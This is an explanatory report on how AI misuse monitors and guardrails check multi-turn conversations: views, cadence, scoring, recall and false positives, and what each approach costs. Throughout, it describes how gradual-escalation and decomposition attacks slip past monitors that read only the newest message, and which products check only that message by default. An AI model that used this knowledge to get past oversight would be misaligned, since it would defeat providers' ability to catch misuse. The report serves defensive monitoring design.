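# Sparse checking of multi-turn conversations and attacks spread across turns

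## What does it mean to check only part of a conversation?

Companies that offer AI chat assistants and agents (assistants that can also use tools, such as a web browser or an email account) have to stop some customers from using them for harm, such as making weapons, committing fraud or breaking into computers. Developers train the underlying language model to refuse harmful requests, but this training sometimes fails. Providers therefore add a monitor, a separate system that reads conversations and scores or blocks harmful use. To save computing time, some providers give the monitor only part of each conversation, such as the newest message or the finished answer. An attacker can then spread a harmful request over many harmless-looking messages, so that no part the monitor reads reveals the attack.

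The gap exists because the model and the monitor can work from different text. A message is one piece of text from the user, the model or a tool, and a turn is one user message together with the model's reply. The model carries no memory from one turn to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that, with the standard programming interface to its model Claude, the customer's software sends the full history with every request. At turn 20, the model rereads the nineteen earlier turns and then reads the new message. Developers can also write earlier replies themselves and attribute them to Claude. Both Anthropic and OpenAI can store the conversation on their own servers, so that the customer sends only what is new. The model still works from the earlier turns, and OpenAI still bills for every token (word fragment) in them.

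The monitor doesn't have to receive the same transcript as the model. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a filter called a guardrail, and its *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* shows developers how to mark the newest message for checking. Most of the guardrail's policies then check only the marked text. Developers can also limit what is checked without giving it much thought. In *Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message*, a bug report for the web publishing system Drupal, abhisekmazumdar pointed out that two safety plug-ins received the whole chat history but inspected only its final message. If a user asked something forbidden at one turn and followed it with something bland, the check on the second turn would pass.

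### View, cadence and scoring rule

Three choices are enough to describe almost any monitor, and *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines them formally. The view is the part of the conversation the monitor reads at each check. The cadence is the set of points at which it checks. The scoring rule turns the text in view into a number for how suspicious it looks.

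The provider then picks a threshold, and the monitor raises a flag at the first check whose score reaches it. If $C$ is the set of points in the cadence, $\sigma_t$ the score at point $t$ and $\theta$ the threshold, the first flag falls at

$$t^* = \min\{t \in C : \sigma_t \ge \theta\}$$

and if no score ever reaches $\theta$, the conversation passes. The formula makes one limit plain: a monitor can flag only at points in its cadence. A monitor that runs only after user messages will never flag at the moment an agent sends an email, however alarming the email.

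The kinds of checking that providers and researchers discuss most fit into this scheme as follows.

| Check | View | Cadence |
|---|---|---|
| Per-turn | The present turn alone | Every turn |
| Whole-context | Everything from the start to the present turn | Usually every turn |
| Sampled | Any | Some turns, or some conversations, by schedule or at random |
| Final-output | The last answer or finished product | Once, at the end |

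Some of the rows can be combined, since sampling determines how often a monitor runs but not how much of the conversation it reads each time. For example, a monitor that runs every tenth turn and reads only the current turn will never read turn 7. If it reads the whole conversation so far, it will read turn 7 at turn 10, three turns late.

A view can also cover more than one turn but less than the whole conversation. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) treats the view as a sliding window that ends at the latest user message and can range from that message alone to the full accumulated history. A narrow window leaves out the context that a multi-turn attack depends on, while a wide one mixes the harmful turn with the harmless turns around it, which can dilute the signal. Wider windows also take more compute. If a monitor re-reads everything at every turn, its total compute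 grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length.

The scoring rule matters because two monitors can read the same text and score different things about it. Many monitors are language models. Pramod and colleagues asked theirs for a suspicion score from 1 to 10, and averaged five attempts for the models they ran on their own machines. They also tested guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe under a written policy, and used the probability of the "unsafe" label as the score. Some of their monitors judged what the user and the tools had written, while others judged what the agent was doing about it. On some attacks, this difference mattered far more than which part of the conversation the monitor read.

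### Before delivery or afterwards

A monitor may run while the user waits or after the user has the answer. This timing is separate from the choice of which parts of the conversation the monitor reads, but it limits how much the monitor can practically read.

A blocking check holds the answer back until the monitor has finished. AWS does this by default for answers streamed in small chunks. In this synchronous mode, described in AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the guardrail scans one or more chunks before releasing them, which adds some delay. The asynchronous mode sends each chunk immediately and scans in the background. If the scan finds something bad, the guardrail blocks the chunks that follow, but the user already has the earlier ones.

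Later checks can run after the whole conversation is over. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes both real-time and later checks on Claude Opus 4. Real-time classifiers read inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of material, at first only material about biological weapons. Offline monitors review traffic afterwards. Anthropic says they perform better because they face looser limits on computing power and time, but they cannot step in right away. They help measure how often attacks get past the real-time classifiers and how often those classifiers block legitimate work, and they help find new attacks for the next round of training.

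The two kinds complement each other. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which offline detection backs up the model's refusals and the classifiers around it. OpenAI has also widened the context that its monitoring systems read for users it rates as high-risk.

How much a late flag is worth depends on the harm. A provider that finds a fraud scheme a day late can still close the account, but it can't recover data that has already been stolen. Pramod and colleagues account for this in their benchmark by marking a harm window in each harmful conversation, from the first point where the agent commits to anything harmful to the point where it carries out the overall goal. In one simulated phishing run of 72 messages, numbered from 0, the window opens at message 25 and closes at message 68. A flag at message 71 correctly identifies the run as harmful but comes too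 late to prevent any of the harm.

### Two ways to spread an attack across turns

Gradual escalation is an attack that moves towards a forbidden request in small steps within one conversation. The attacker starts with a harmless topic related to that request, and each later message asks for slightly more, usually by building on the model's last reply. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) introduced the best-known example, Crescendo, in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* and tested it on commercial chat services.

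A decomposition attack splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. The attacker then combines the answers. The requests can all be in one conversation or spread across many. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives a real case from a threat report, in which people who wanted remote jobs under false identities had a chatbot draft cover letters and answer interview questions. Each request, taken alone, was for ordinary help.

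Both attacks defeat a check on single messages because the probability of harmful intent looks close to zero from the newest message alone, even when it can approach one for a monitor that also reads the history. Russinovich and Salem (2025) note in *Crescendo* that their escalation attack is not effective on systems that keep no conversation history, so the attacker relies on the model to read text that the monitor may skip.

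They differ at the end of the conversation. An escalation usually finishes with a harmful answer, because the attacker wants the forbidden text. This gives a check on the output something to detect, and Russinovich and Salem name output filters as the one existing defence they know of against multi-turn attacks. But in the manual tests that Russinovich, Salem and Eldan ran on Google's Gemini Pro chat service, the attack worked on all ten tasks and a filter on the finished output fired on only two.

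Every reply in a decomposition may be harmless and acceptable under the provider's policy, even as the attacker's knowledge grows. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from an ordinary jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's refusals), which succeeds when the model produces an output from a forbidden set. Anyone holding that output can verify the success. An "inferential" attacker succeeds by learning something, so the paper measures the attack by how much the attacker's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question rises after a series of permitted exchanges.

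Splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces leaves a monitor nothing to catch if the pieces are assembled where it can't see them, but not if an agent carries out all the steps itself. In the attack that Brown and colleagues study, a strong, well-guarded model answers the sub-questions, and a weaker model without safeguards assembles the answers on the attacker's own computer, so the provider's monitor never sees the result. In the phishing run above, the user also hands over the task in harmless-looking instalments, but the agent still sends the deceptive emails and mails out the stolen data, which gives a monitor that reads the agent's actions evidence to work with.

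### Recall, false positives and the base rate

Suppose a monitor gives each of nine conversations a suspicion score from 1 to 10. The four harmful conversations score 9, 8, 6 and 3, and the five harmless ones score 7, 5, 2, 2 and 1.

With the threshold at 6, the monitor flags three of the four harmful conversations, so its recall (the share of harmful conversations it flags) is 75%. It also flags one of the five harmless conversations, the one that scored 7, so its false-positive rate (the share of harmless conversations it flags) is 20%. Raising the threshold to 8 removes the false flag but cuts recall to 50%. Lowering it to 3 catches every harmful conversation but raises the false-positive rate to 40%.

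AUC ("area under the curve") measures how well a monitor separates harmful from harmless conversations without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. The example has 4 harmful and 5 harmless conversations, which gives 4 × 5 = 20 pairs. The harmful conversations that scored 9 and 8 are each above all five harmless ones, the one that scored 6 is above four, and the one that scored 3 is above three. The harmful conversation therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, for an AUC of 0.85. A perfect monitor would have an AUC of 1, and random guessing would average 0.5.

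The effect of the scoring rule depends on the attack. Pramod and colleagues gave two monitors the full conversation so far and tested them on prompt injection, in which a harmful instruction reaches the agent inside a web page or an email. The monitor that scored the intent of the tasks in the conversation had an AUC of 0.52, while the one that scored the agent's current action had an AUC of 0.985. On decomposition attacks their AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.96 and 0.95 respectively.

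AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that no provider could use. Recall at a fixed, acceptable false-positive rate is more useful in practice, but some monitors cannot reach an acceptable rate at all. One design that Pramod and colleagues built gave its top score to about a quarter of the harmless conversations in their decomposition test. Any threshold that flagged anything also flagged all of those conversations, so the design could not meet their 10% limit on false positives.

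An error rate per turn also differs from an error rate per conversation, because a monitor that checks every turn can be wrong on each one. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a harmless 20-turn conversation is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Real errors tend to cluster (a nurse who asks about overdoses may trigger the monitor repeatedly), so the true figure is probably lower, but it can still be well above 1%.

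Because misuse is rare, even a monitor with a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false flags. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 conversations are harmful, and a monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% per conversation. It would correctly flag 90 harmful conversations and wrongly flag 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 10,000, so roughly one flag in 112 would be correct. For half the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

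Benchmarks hide this because they contain a far higher proportion of harmful cases than real traffic does. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations, about 99% of the same monitor's flags would be correct. For this reason, Pramod and colleagues avoid measures that depend on the proportion of harmful conversations, and report recall at a false-positive rate of at most 10%. Even that limit is generous for a large service. Applied to the million conversations above, it would allow almost 100,000 false flags. That might be tolerable if each flag only triggered a second automated check, but it would not be if each one cut off a customer or required human review.

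## Which parts of a conversation do deployed products check?

Many products check only the newest user message unless a developer changes the settings. Drupal, the publishing system in abhisekmazumdar's bug report, also has a plug-in that sends users' messages to an outside moderation service and blocks any request the service flags. According to Drupal's *Moderation Guardrail*, the plug-in sends only the latest user message by default and never checks the model's answers. Site owners can turn on "Scan all user messages". abhisekmazumdar suggested a similar option for the two plug-ins in the bug report, to widen their coverage without changing how existing sites behave.

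The option protects less than its name implies, because the plug-in sends each message to the moderation service separately and the service still checks it without context. In an ordinary chat, the plug-in already checked each old message when it was new. Scanning the history again helps only if it contains messages the plug-in never saw, perhaps because the site owner switched the plug-in on midway. If an attacker escalates in steps that each look harmless, every step passes under either setting.

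The developers of GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot for the British government's website, chose to check the chatbot's answers. Their decision record, *Output guardrails* (2024), followed tests in which people deliberately tried to make the system misbehave. The tests exposed problems that the developers didn't think they could fix by rewording the model's instructions. They considered making a separate model call for each safety rule, which would have been more flexible and easier to inspect, but would have used more tokens, taken longer and run into request limits. They settled on one call to OpenAI's GPT-4o after each answer, with all the rules in a single prompt, partly to meet the deadline for a live pilot. They planned to watch the false-positive rate closely. Because the pilot was closed to the public, they accepted that the check would miss some inappropriate messages.

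### What the large services read

Amazon's guardrail has a wider default than Drupal's. If the developer marks no text for checking, the guardrail checks every message in the request. But AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* suggests that conversational applications may need to check only what the user typed, without the history. AWS's *Build safe generative AI applications like a Pro* (2026) tells developers to check only the newest input or a few recent turns. It acknowledges that some attacks span several turns, but suggests starting with one turn and adjusting from there.

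Other companies' software can change what reaches Amazon's guardrail. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, has an option in *BedrockGuardrailConfig*, off by default, to check only the latest user message. agentgateway, a program that sits between applications and models, sends the guardrail the developer's standing instructions, the messages and the results of tool calls unless someone narrows the selection.

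By default, the safety system for OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure cloud checks the latest user message for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Microsoft describes this default for the older, "classic" version of its developer portal. Developers can add a detector for attempts to override the model's rules. According to Microsoft's *Prompt Shields*, this detector reads a user prompt and any accompanying documents. It looks for fake conversations pasted into a single message, among other attacks, but Microsoft describes no way to give it the real conversation.

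Google's filter, Model Armor, inspects each prompt and each response as a separate, single-turn request, which Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* lists as a limitation. A developer could paste several turns into one request, but Kong, which makes software for connecting applications to Model Armor, warns in *AI GCP Model Armor* that combining messages makes the results less accurate. It recommends checking only the last user message "for highest accuracy" but gives no measurements to support this. The warning is plausible for a filter designed for single messages, but it may not apply to a monitor designed for conversations.

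OpenAI leaves developers more choice over what to check. According to OpenAI's specification, its moderation service accepts a piece of text, a list of texts, or a mix of text and images. It has no format for conversations, so a developer who wants the service to consider context has to include it in the text.

Some monitors read the conversation history but judge only the last message. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives a standard prompt for Llama Guard 4, a guard model that developers can download and run themselves. The prompt contains the conversation and asks for a verdict on "ONLY THE LAST" message from the user or the model being monitored. Mistral AI, a French developer, likewise trained its moderation model to classify the last message in light of the earlier ones, on the grounds that what counts as undesirable depends on context. Because such a monitor reads the history,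 it can recognise when "Can you make it more detailed?" refers to something dangerous. It has more trouble with a decomposition attack, because the last message may be acceptable even in context.

OpenAI also publishes Guardrails, a library of ready-made checks. One of them, described in *Jailbreak Detection*, looks for attacks that build up over several turns. By default, it reads up to the last ten turns, but developers can change the number. OpenAI tested it on 4,000 conversations, half of them attacks. With the default model, GPT-4.1 mini, the AUC was 0.928, but recall was zero at a false-positive rate of 1%. The larger GPT-4.1 caught every attack at that rate. That result probably overstates how well the check would work with real customers. The harmless conversations were five-turn dialogues that GPT-4.1 itself had written, while the attacks came from other collections, which may have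 made the two easier to tell apart.

| Product | What it reads by default | What it judges |
|---|---|---|
| Drupal's moderation plug-in | Latest user message | That message |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Every message in the request, then the answer | All of that text |
| Azure's harm filters for OpenAI models | Latest user message | That message |
| Google Model Armor | One prompt or one response | That prompt or response |
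| OpenAI's moderation service | Whatever the developer submits | All of that text |
| OpenAI's jailbreak check | Up to the last ten turns | Whether an attack is under way |
| Mistral's conversation moderation | The conversation | Last message |
| Llama Guard 4 | The conversation the developer supplies | Last message from the user or the model |

For agents, it also matters whether the monitor checks what passes between the model and its tools. Amazon's guardrail, when attached through the Converse interface, doesn't check the inputs the model gives to tools or the results they return. If an agent sends an email through a tool, those inputs include the recipient and the text of the email. A monitor with the same limits would have missed the deceptive emails themselves in the phishing run that Pramod and colleagues simulated.

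OpenAI covers more of this text. Developers can request moderation scores along with a model's answer, one set for the input and one for the output, and these scores cover any tool results and tool-call details in the conversation. agentgateway reads tool results by default, but it reads tool-call details only if a developer turns this on.

### How the services charge

AWS charges by the "text unit", a block of up to 1,000 characters. It rounds up partial blocks, so it bills the 5,600-character text in its *Amazon Bedrock pricing* example as six units. It charges separately for each type of check, such as the harmful-content filter or the list of forbidden topics. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, customers pay for checking the input and again for checking the answer. If the guardrail blocks the input, they pay for that check but not for the model.

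AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) announced a price of $0.15 per 1,000 text units for both the content filter and forbidden topics, which works out to a cut from $0.75 and $1.00 respectively. Simple word filters are free.

Google Cloud's *Model Armor* is free for the first 2 million tokens a month and costs $0.10 for each further million. At Google's estimate of about four characters per token, Amazon's rate is about $0.60 per million tokens for each type of check. Llama Guard 4 has no charge per check, but the developer has to provide the hardware. The model has 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and fits on a single graphics processor.

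OpenAI's moderation service is free, and Mistral AI lists its current moderation model as free, so price can't fully explain why developers check so little of each conversation. Drupal recommends OpenAI's service partly because it is free, but the Drupal plug-in sends only the newest message by default.

### Why developers check less

Where a service does charge by length, rechecking the history costs money at every turn. Strands Agents gives cost and performance as the reasons for its latest-message option. AWS makes a fuller case in *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows*, which covers AI systems that write software. In a typical session, the application resends 2,000 to 5,000 characters of standing instructions and a growing history with each request, while the user's new message may be only about 200 characters.

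Frequent checks can exceed a service's capacity before they exceed the budget. AWS describes a team whose guardrail worked well in a pilot with two developers, but when fifteen started work together, the service began to reject their requests. By default, the guardrail checked each answer every 50 characters as the model wrote it, so a 5,000-character piece of code triggered 100 checks. Fifteen developers each generating one such piece would trigger 1,500. Raising the interval to 1,000 characters cuts the checks for each piece from 100 to five.

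AWS also advises these teams to stop checking continuously and instead check the user's new input, the finished code, and any code about to be saved to a file or added to the shared project. It compares this to programmers running tests when they submit a change, rather than after every line they type. AWS argues that rescanning unchanged text uses capacity without making anyone safer.

That argument holds for some kinds of harm. If the guardrail is looking for a leaked password, a second scan of the same text will add little. But if the danger lies in how a new request combines with earlier ones, the monitor needs the unchanged text to judge the new message. The check before saving has one clear advantage over the default, because coding agents usually write files through tool calls, and Amazon's guardrail doesn't otherwise read the details of those calls.

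Delay is another reason for developers to keep checks small. In OpenAI's tests of its jailbreak check, the median time was about 1.5 seconds with GPT-4.1 mini, 3 seconds with GPT-4.1 and 7.4 seconds with GPT-5. That is a long wait if the user sees nothing until the check finishes. The library can hide some of this delay by checking the input while the model is already writing, as OpenAI's *Quickstart* describes. AWS offers a similar option, but warns that the customer then pays for the model's answer even when the guardrail rejects the request.

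The delay from checking the answer is harder to hide. When a developer asks OpenAI for moderation scores along with an answer, the scores arrive only after the model has finished writing. To check the answer before the user reads any of it, the developer has to hold back the whole answer instead of showing the words as the model writes them.

AWS is most concerned about false alarms from old messages, and its solution is to stop checking the history. In its example, a company forbids its chatbot to discuss bananas. A user asks whether the company sells bananas, and the guardrail blocks the question. The user then asks to book a flight. If the guardrail checks the whole history, it blocks this harmless request too, because the history still contains the word "bananas", and the user can't get any further.

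Another fix is OpenAI's advice that developers add a message to the history only after it passes the checks, so that a blocked message doesn't come back at every turn. Llama Guard 4 avoids the problem by judging only the last message. The banana example is therefore a reason not to score old messages as if they were new, but it doesn't show that a monitor should ignore them. OpenAI's approach also removes evidence of the user's attempt, so a provider that wants to notice repeated attempts would need to keep a separate record.

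Privacy may also discourage a service from keeping conversations. Google says that Model Armor processes text in memory and discards it immediately unless the customer turns on logging, which explains why the service doesn't keep earlier turns. It doesn't explain why the service checks each turn alone, because an application could send the history with every request, as it already does for the model, and the service could read all of it without storing it. Google doesn't give privacy as the reason for the single-turn limit.

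Convenience may sometimes be the only reason a product leaves part of a conversation unchecked. The plug-ins in the Drupal bug report had access to the conversation history but didn't use it. Once thousands of sites rely on such a default, changing it could block conversations that used to go through.

Defaults also determine what happens when a check fails, so a product meant to check every turn may skip some. Drupal's plug-in stops the request if the site owner hasn't set up a suitable moderation service. On Google's platform for its Gemini models, requests continue unchecked if Model Armor is temporarily unreachable, according to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*. If a customer turns on Model Armor for a whole project there, it only records violations until the customer sets it to block them. OpenAI's library also continues by default when a check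 fails to run, while Mistral AI lets the developer choose, according to its *Moderation & Guardrailing*.

### What companies disclose about their own monitoring

These products are tools for other developers, and their documentation reveals little about how AI companies monitor their own chat services. Mistral is a partial exception. When it introduced its moderation service, it said that its chatbot, Le Chat, used the same one.

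Anthropic and OpenAI have described their monitoring in more general terms. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers read inputs and outputs in real time. OpenAI decided to read more context for high-risk users, which implies that it reads less for everyone else.

Such statements leave unclear how much of the conversation the monitor checks. "Input" could mean only the newest message or all the text the model receives with it. An outside researcher can't tell from the word alone whether an attack spread over twenty turns would be visible to the monitor.

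It's also unclear how much of a conversation some developer tools check. Requests to Mistral's chat service include the full list of messages, and its built-in guardrails check the request before it reaches the model, but Mistral doesn't specify how much of the list they score. OpenAI doesn't specify how its input scores treat earlier messages either. Developers can partly test this by placing a plainly forbidden sentence in an old message, following it with a harmless one and seeing whether the service flags the request. A flag would show that the service checks old messages, but not whether it considers them together. AWS, by contrast, lets developers turn on detailed reporting to see how many characters the guardrail checked and how many the request contained. In one of AWS's own examples, the guardrail checked 39 of 72 characters.

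## What does each way of checking cost?

A provider that runs its own monitor on a language model pays for the tokens the monitor reads and the tokens it writes. Pramod and colleagues combine the two in a formula for the cost of monitoring one conversation:

$$\text{Cost} = \kappa_{\text{in}} \sum_{t \in C} \ell(V_t) \; + \; \kappa_{\text{out}} \, N_s \sum_{t \in C} \ell(o_t)$$

As before, $C$ is the cadence. $V_t$ is the view at point $t$ and $\ell$ is length in tokens, so the first sum is the total number of tokens the monitor reads over all its checks. $\kappa_{\text{in}}$ is the price per token read. $o_t$ is what the monitor writes at point $t$, usually a score with a short explanation, and $\kappa_{\text{out}}$ is the price per token written. $N_s$ is the number of samples, or how many times the monitor scores the same text so the provider can average the results.

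A per-turn check reads each token once, so its reading bill grows in step with the conversation. A whole-context check reads the first turn again at every later turn, as *TurnCost* (2026) points out for coding agents that resend their history. If a conversation has $n$ turns of $m$ tokens each, a whole-context check at every turn reads

$$m(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = \frac{m\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens. For long conversations this is close to $mn^2/2$, so doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the bill. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) derives the same sum and compares it with a system that limits its reading to a fixed $W$ tokens per turn. That system reads only $nW$ tokens in total.

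### Twenty turns of 500 tokens

Suppose a conversation has 20 turns of 500 tokens each, or 10,000 tokens. This example uses the prices of Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model that Anthropic recommends for jobs such as classification. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists it at $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written. OpenAI charges the same for its small model, GPT-6 Luna.

| Check | Calculation | Tokens read | Reading cost per million conversations |
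|---|---|---|---|
| Per-turn | 20 × 500 | 10,000 | $1,000 |
| Whole-context, every turn | 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) | 105,000 | $10,500 |
| Whole-context, every fifth turn | 2,500 + 5,000 + 7,500 + 10,000 | 25,000 | $2,500 |
| Whole-context, a random one turn in five | 105,000 ÷ 5 | 21,000 (expected) | $2,100 |
| Whole-context, once at the end | 1 × 10,000 | 10,000 | $1,000 |
| Last turn alone | 1 × 500 | 500 | $50 |
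| Running summary plus the new turn | 20 × (300 + 500) | 16,000 | $1,600 |

The monitor reads less text on the random schedule than on the fixed one because the fixed checks fall on the last turn of each group of five, when the history is longest. The running summary is a 300-token digest that the monitor reads in place of the earlier turns.

A whole-context check at every turn reads 10.5 times as many tokens as a per-turn check, but it costs only about one cent per conversation. The choice of model affects the cost far more. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, costs $8 per million tokens read, which would raise the total from $10,500 to $840,000.

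The table leaves out two things that add to the cost. One is a second check within each turn, which a provider needs if it wants to stop bad requests before the model answers and bad answers before the user sees them. If each turn consists of two 250-token messages, whole-context checks after every message read 205,000 tokens, compared with 105,000 for one check per turn.

The other is the monitor's own instructions, which it has to read at every check. They can be longer than the turn it is judging. *Signals and Queries* (2026) found that asking a language model about each of 36 policies separately took 36 calls and about 69,000 prompt tokens for every user turn.

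Even modest instructions change which check reads fewer tokens. With 1,500 tokens of instructions, the per-turn check reads 40,000 tokens over the conversation, while the whole-context check at every fifth turn reads 31,000. The whole-context check reads fewer because the monitor reads its instructions four times instead of twenty.

### Reusing text the monitor has already read

Prompt caching avoids most of the computation needed to reread a conversation. When a language model reads a text, it computes internal values for each token that depend only on that token and the ones before it. The service can store these values and load them when a later request begins with exactly the same text. This works well for a growing conversation because each request repeats the previous one and adds text at the end.

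On Haiku 5.5, caching new text costs $0.125 per million tokens, 25% more than ordinary reading, and reading it back costs $0.01 per million. Checking the whole context at every turn of the example caches 10,000 tokens and reads back 95,000. This costs about $2,200 per million conversations, compared with $10,500 without caching. It is also less than the $2,500 for checking every fifth turn without caching.

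The saving depends on how the developer arranges the text and how quickly the user replies. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a change anywhere in the stored text makes everything after it unusable. If a developer puts the current time at the top of the monitor's instructions, the monitor will never reuse anything. The stored text also expires if no request uses it for five minutes, including the time the service spends writing its answer. If every user in the example took longer than that to reply, the provider would pay the storage price on all 105,000 tokens, or $13,125 per million conversations, which is more than it would pay without caching. Anthropic also offers storage for an hour at twice the ordinary reading price, which would bring the total to $2,950.

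Sparse checks gain less from caching because more time passes between them. If a monitor runs every fifth turn, its stored text will often have expired by the next check. A per-turn check can reuse its instructions but not the conversation, because it never reads the same turn twice. Storing those turns would waste money, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found with models that grade answers against a list of criteria. OpenAI billed nearly all of the new text one model reviewed as cache storage, at $0.25 per million tokens instead of the $0.20 it would have cost without the cache.

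Sliding windows have a similar problem. From turn 11 on, a monitor that reads only the last ten turns starts at a different place each time, so the stored conversation no longer matches. In the example, this monitor would cost about $5,900 per million conversations, even with caching for the first ten turns. Reading the entire conversation with caching would cost less than half as much.

The monitor usually can't reuse the assistant's cached text. *TurnCost* notes that a developer who switches models partway through a task has to pay for the new model to process the whole context. For the same reason, a monitor that runs on a different model from the assistant needs its own cache.

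For comparison, suppose the assistant runs on Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-priced model, and each turn consists of 100 tokens from the user and 400 from the model. With caching, the assistant costs about $113,000 per million conversations. Whole-context monitoring with Haiku 5.5 would add about 2% with caching and 9% without, so the price of reading is a weak reason for such a provider to check less. It would be a much stronger reason if the monitor ran on Fable 5.2, because reading alone would then cost about $119,000 even with caching, more than the assistant.

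### What the monitor writes

On both small models, a written token costs five times as much as a read one, and caching doesn't reduce the price of written tokens. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, written tokens made up 79% of the cost of running one model when it judged each criterion separately and 88% when it judged them all at once.

The main monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested could write up to 200 tokens per check, enough for two or three sentences and a score. At that length, each check adds $100 per million conversations to the example's cost, and averaging five samples adds $500.

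| Check | No explanation | One 200-token explanation per check | Five explanations per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-turn | $1,000 | $3,000 | $11,000 |
| Whole-context, every turn | $10,500 | $12,500 | $20,500 |
| Whole-context, every turn, with caching | $2,200 | $4,200 | $12,200 |
| Whole-context, every fifth turn | $2,500 | $2,900 | $4,500 |
| Whole-context, once at the end | $1,000 | $1,100 | $1,500 |
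| Running summary plus the new turn | $4,600 | $6,600 | $14,600 |

As a monitor writes more per check, its cost depends more on the number of checks and less on how much of the conversation each check reads. With five explanations per check, the per-turn monitor costs more than twice as much as the one that reads the whole conversation every fifth turn. The running summary also looks less attractive once the cost of writing is included, because writing a new 300-token summary at every turn adds $3,000.

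The formula multiplies only the written tokens by the number of samples. This is correct when a provider runs the model on its own machines and draws five answers from one reading of the input. But Pramod and colleagues accessed their two commercial models through services that return one answer per request, so five samples would require five requests, each with its own charge for reading the input. Caching reduces the extra charge only if the provider waits for the first answer to begin before sending the other requests.

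Step-by-step reasoning can cost more than everything else combined. When Pramod and colleagues prompted their monitors to reason before scoring, the monitors wrote 38 to 113 times as many tokens, and detection improved little or not at all. One prompt, which told the monitor to list several hypotheses about the user's goal, produced about 52,600 tokens per conversation. At Haiku 5.5's price, those tokens would cost $26,300 per million conversations, more than twice the cost of reading the whole history at every turn without caching.

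A monitor can also generate many tokens without producing a usable score. Pramod and colleagues found that one model, left in its default reasoning mode, used up its token allowance before it reached a score. Its output rose from about 3,900 to 13,900 tokens per conversation, while its AUC fell from 0.967 to 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The software recorded the missing scores as the lowest possible suspicion, so the output showed no sign of an error.

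### Longer conversations

For a 200-turn conversation, a per-turn check costs one cent in reading, while a whole-context check at every turn costs about a dollar. Caching cuts the dollar to 11 cents by making each rereading cheaper, but the amount of rereading still grows with the square of the conversation's length. The cached whole-context check therefore costs 2.2 times as much as the per-turn check at 20 turns and 11 times as much at 200.

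Some prices also rise sharply for long requests. Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much for any request over 100,000 tokens, even if most of the text comes from the cache. In a conversation with 500-token turns, a whole-context check without caching costs one cent at turn 200 and five cents at turn 201. The monitor's instructions add tokens too, so the increase would come a few turns earlier.

Providers can't easily predict how long a conversation will be. *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026) found that the same coding task, run with the same settings, took between 7 and 18 turns. If each turn were 500 tokens, a check that reads each turn once would read 2.6 times as many tokens in the longest run as in the shortest, and a check that rereads the whole conversation at every turn would read about 6 times as many.

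### Delay, human review and blocked users

Checks can also make users wait. OpenAI measured a median time of 1.5 seconds for its jailbreak check with GPT-4.1 mini. At that speed, 20 blocking checks would add 30 seconds to a conversation, and four would add six seconds. A single check after the conversation adds no wait. It can also use the half-price batch services that Anthropic and OpenAI offer for work that isn't urgent, which would reduce its cost to $500 per million conversations.

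*Prompt caching with Claude* (Anthropic, 2024) reports that caching cuts delay by up to 85% and cost by up to 90% for long prompts. Those are best cases, and caching doesn't shorten the time the monitor spends writing.

Human review can cost more than the monitor. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for protecting government chatbots, estimates that a reviewer needs 2 to 15 minutes per case. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of a million harmless conversations, reviewing the 10,000 flags would take 333 to 2,500 hours. At an assumed $30 an hour, that is $10,000 to $75,000, compared with $2,200 for the monitor to read every conversation in full at every turn with caching. A provider that saves on tokens by using a less accurate monitor could therefore spend more overall.

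*StepShield* (2026) shows how large this effect can be. It compared monitors on agent runs, 8.1% of which contained rogue behaviour. A monitor based on fixed patterns, which needs no language model, caught 86% of the rogue runs but also flagged 78% of the harmless ones, so 91% of its alerts were false. A language-model monitor caught 95.4% of the rogue runs and flagged 5.6% of the harmless ones, so about 40% of its alerts were false.

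*StepShield* calls 8.1% a realistic rate, but it is far too high for a general chat service. If 100 conversations in a million are harmful, the better monitor produces about 590 alerts for each real case. At 2 to 15 minutes per alert, a reviewer would need 20 to 147 hours to find one real case.

Some research on monitoring assumes that people can review only 2% of an agent's runs, while Pramod and colleagues set the limit at 10%. They tested three main monitors on two kinds of attack using Gemma 4, an open model from Google. In five of the six combinations, no threshold kept false alarms within 2%.

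Reviewers may also spend time on attacks that have already failed. In another test, Pramod and colleagues altered harmful conversations so that the agent refused at its first harmful step. With most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations. Some providers will want to know about such attempts, but the flags prevent no harm and take up time that reviewers could spend on attacks still under way.

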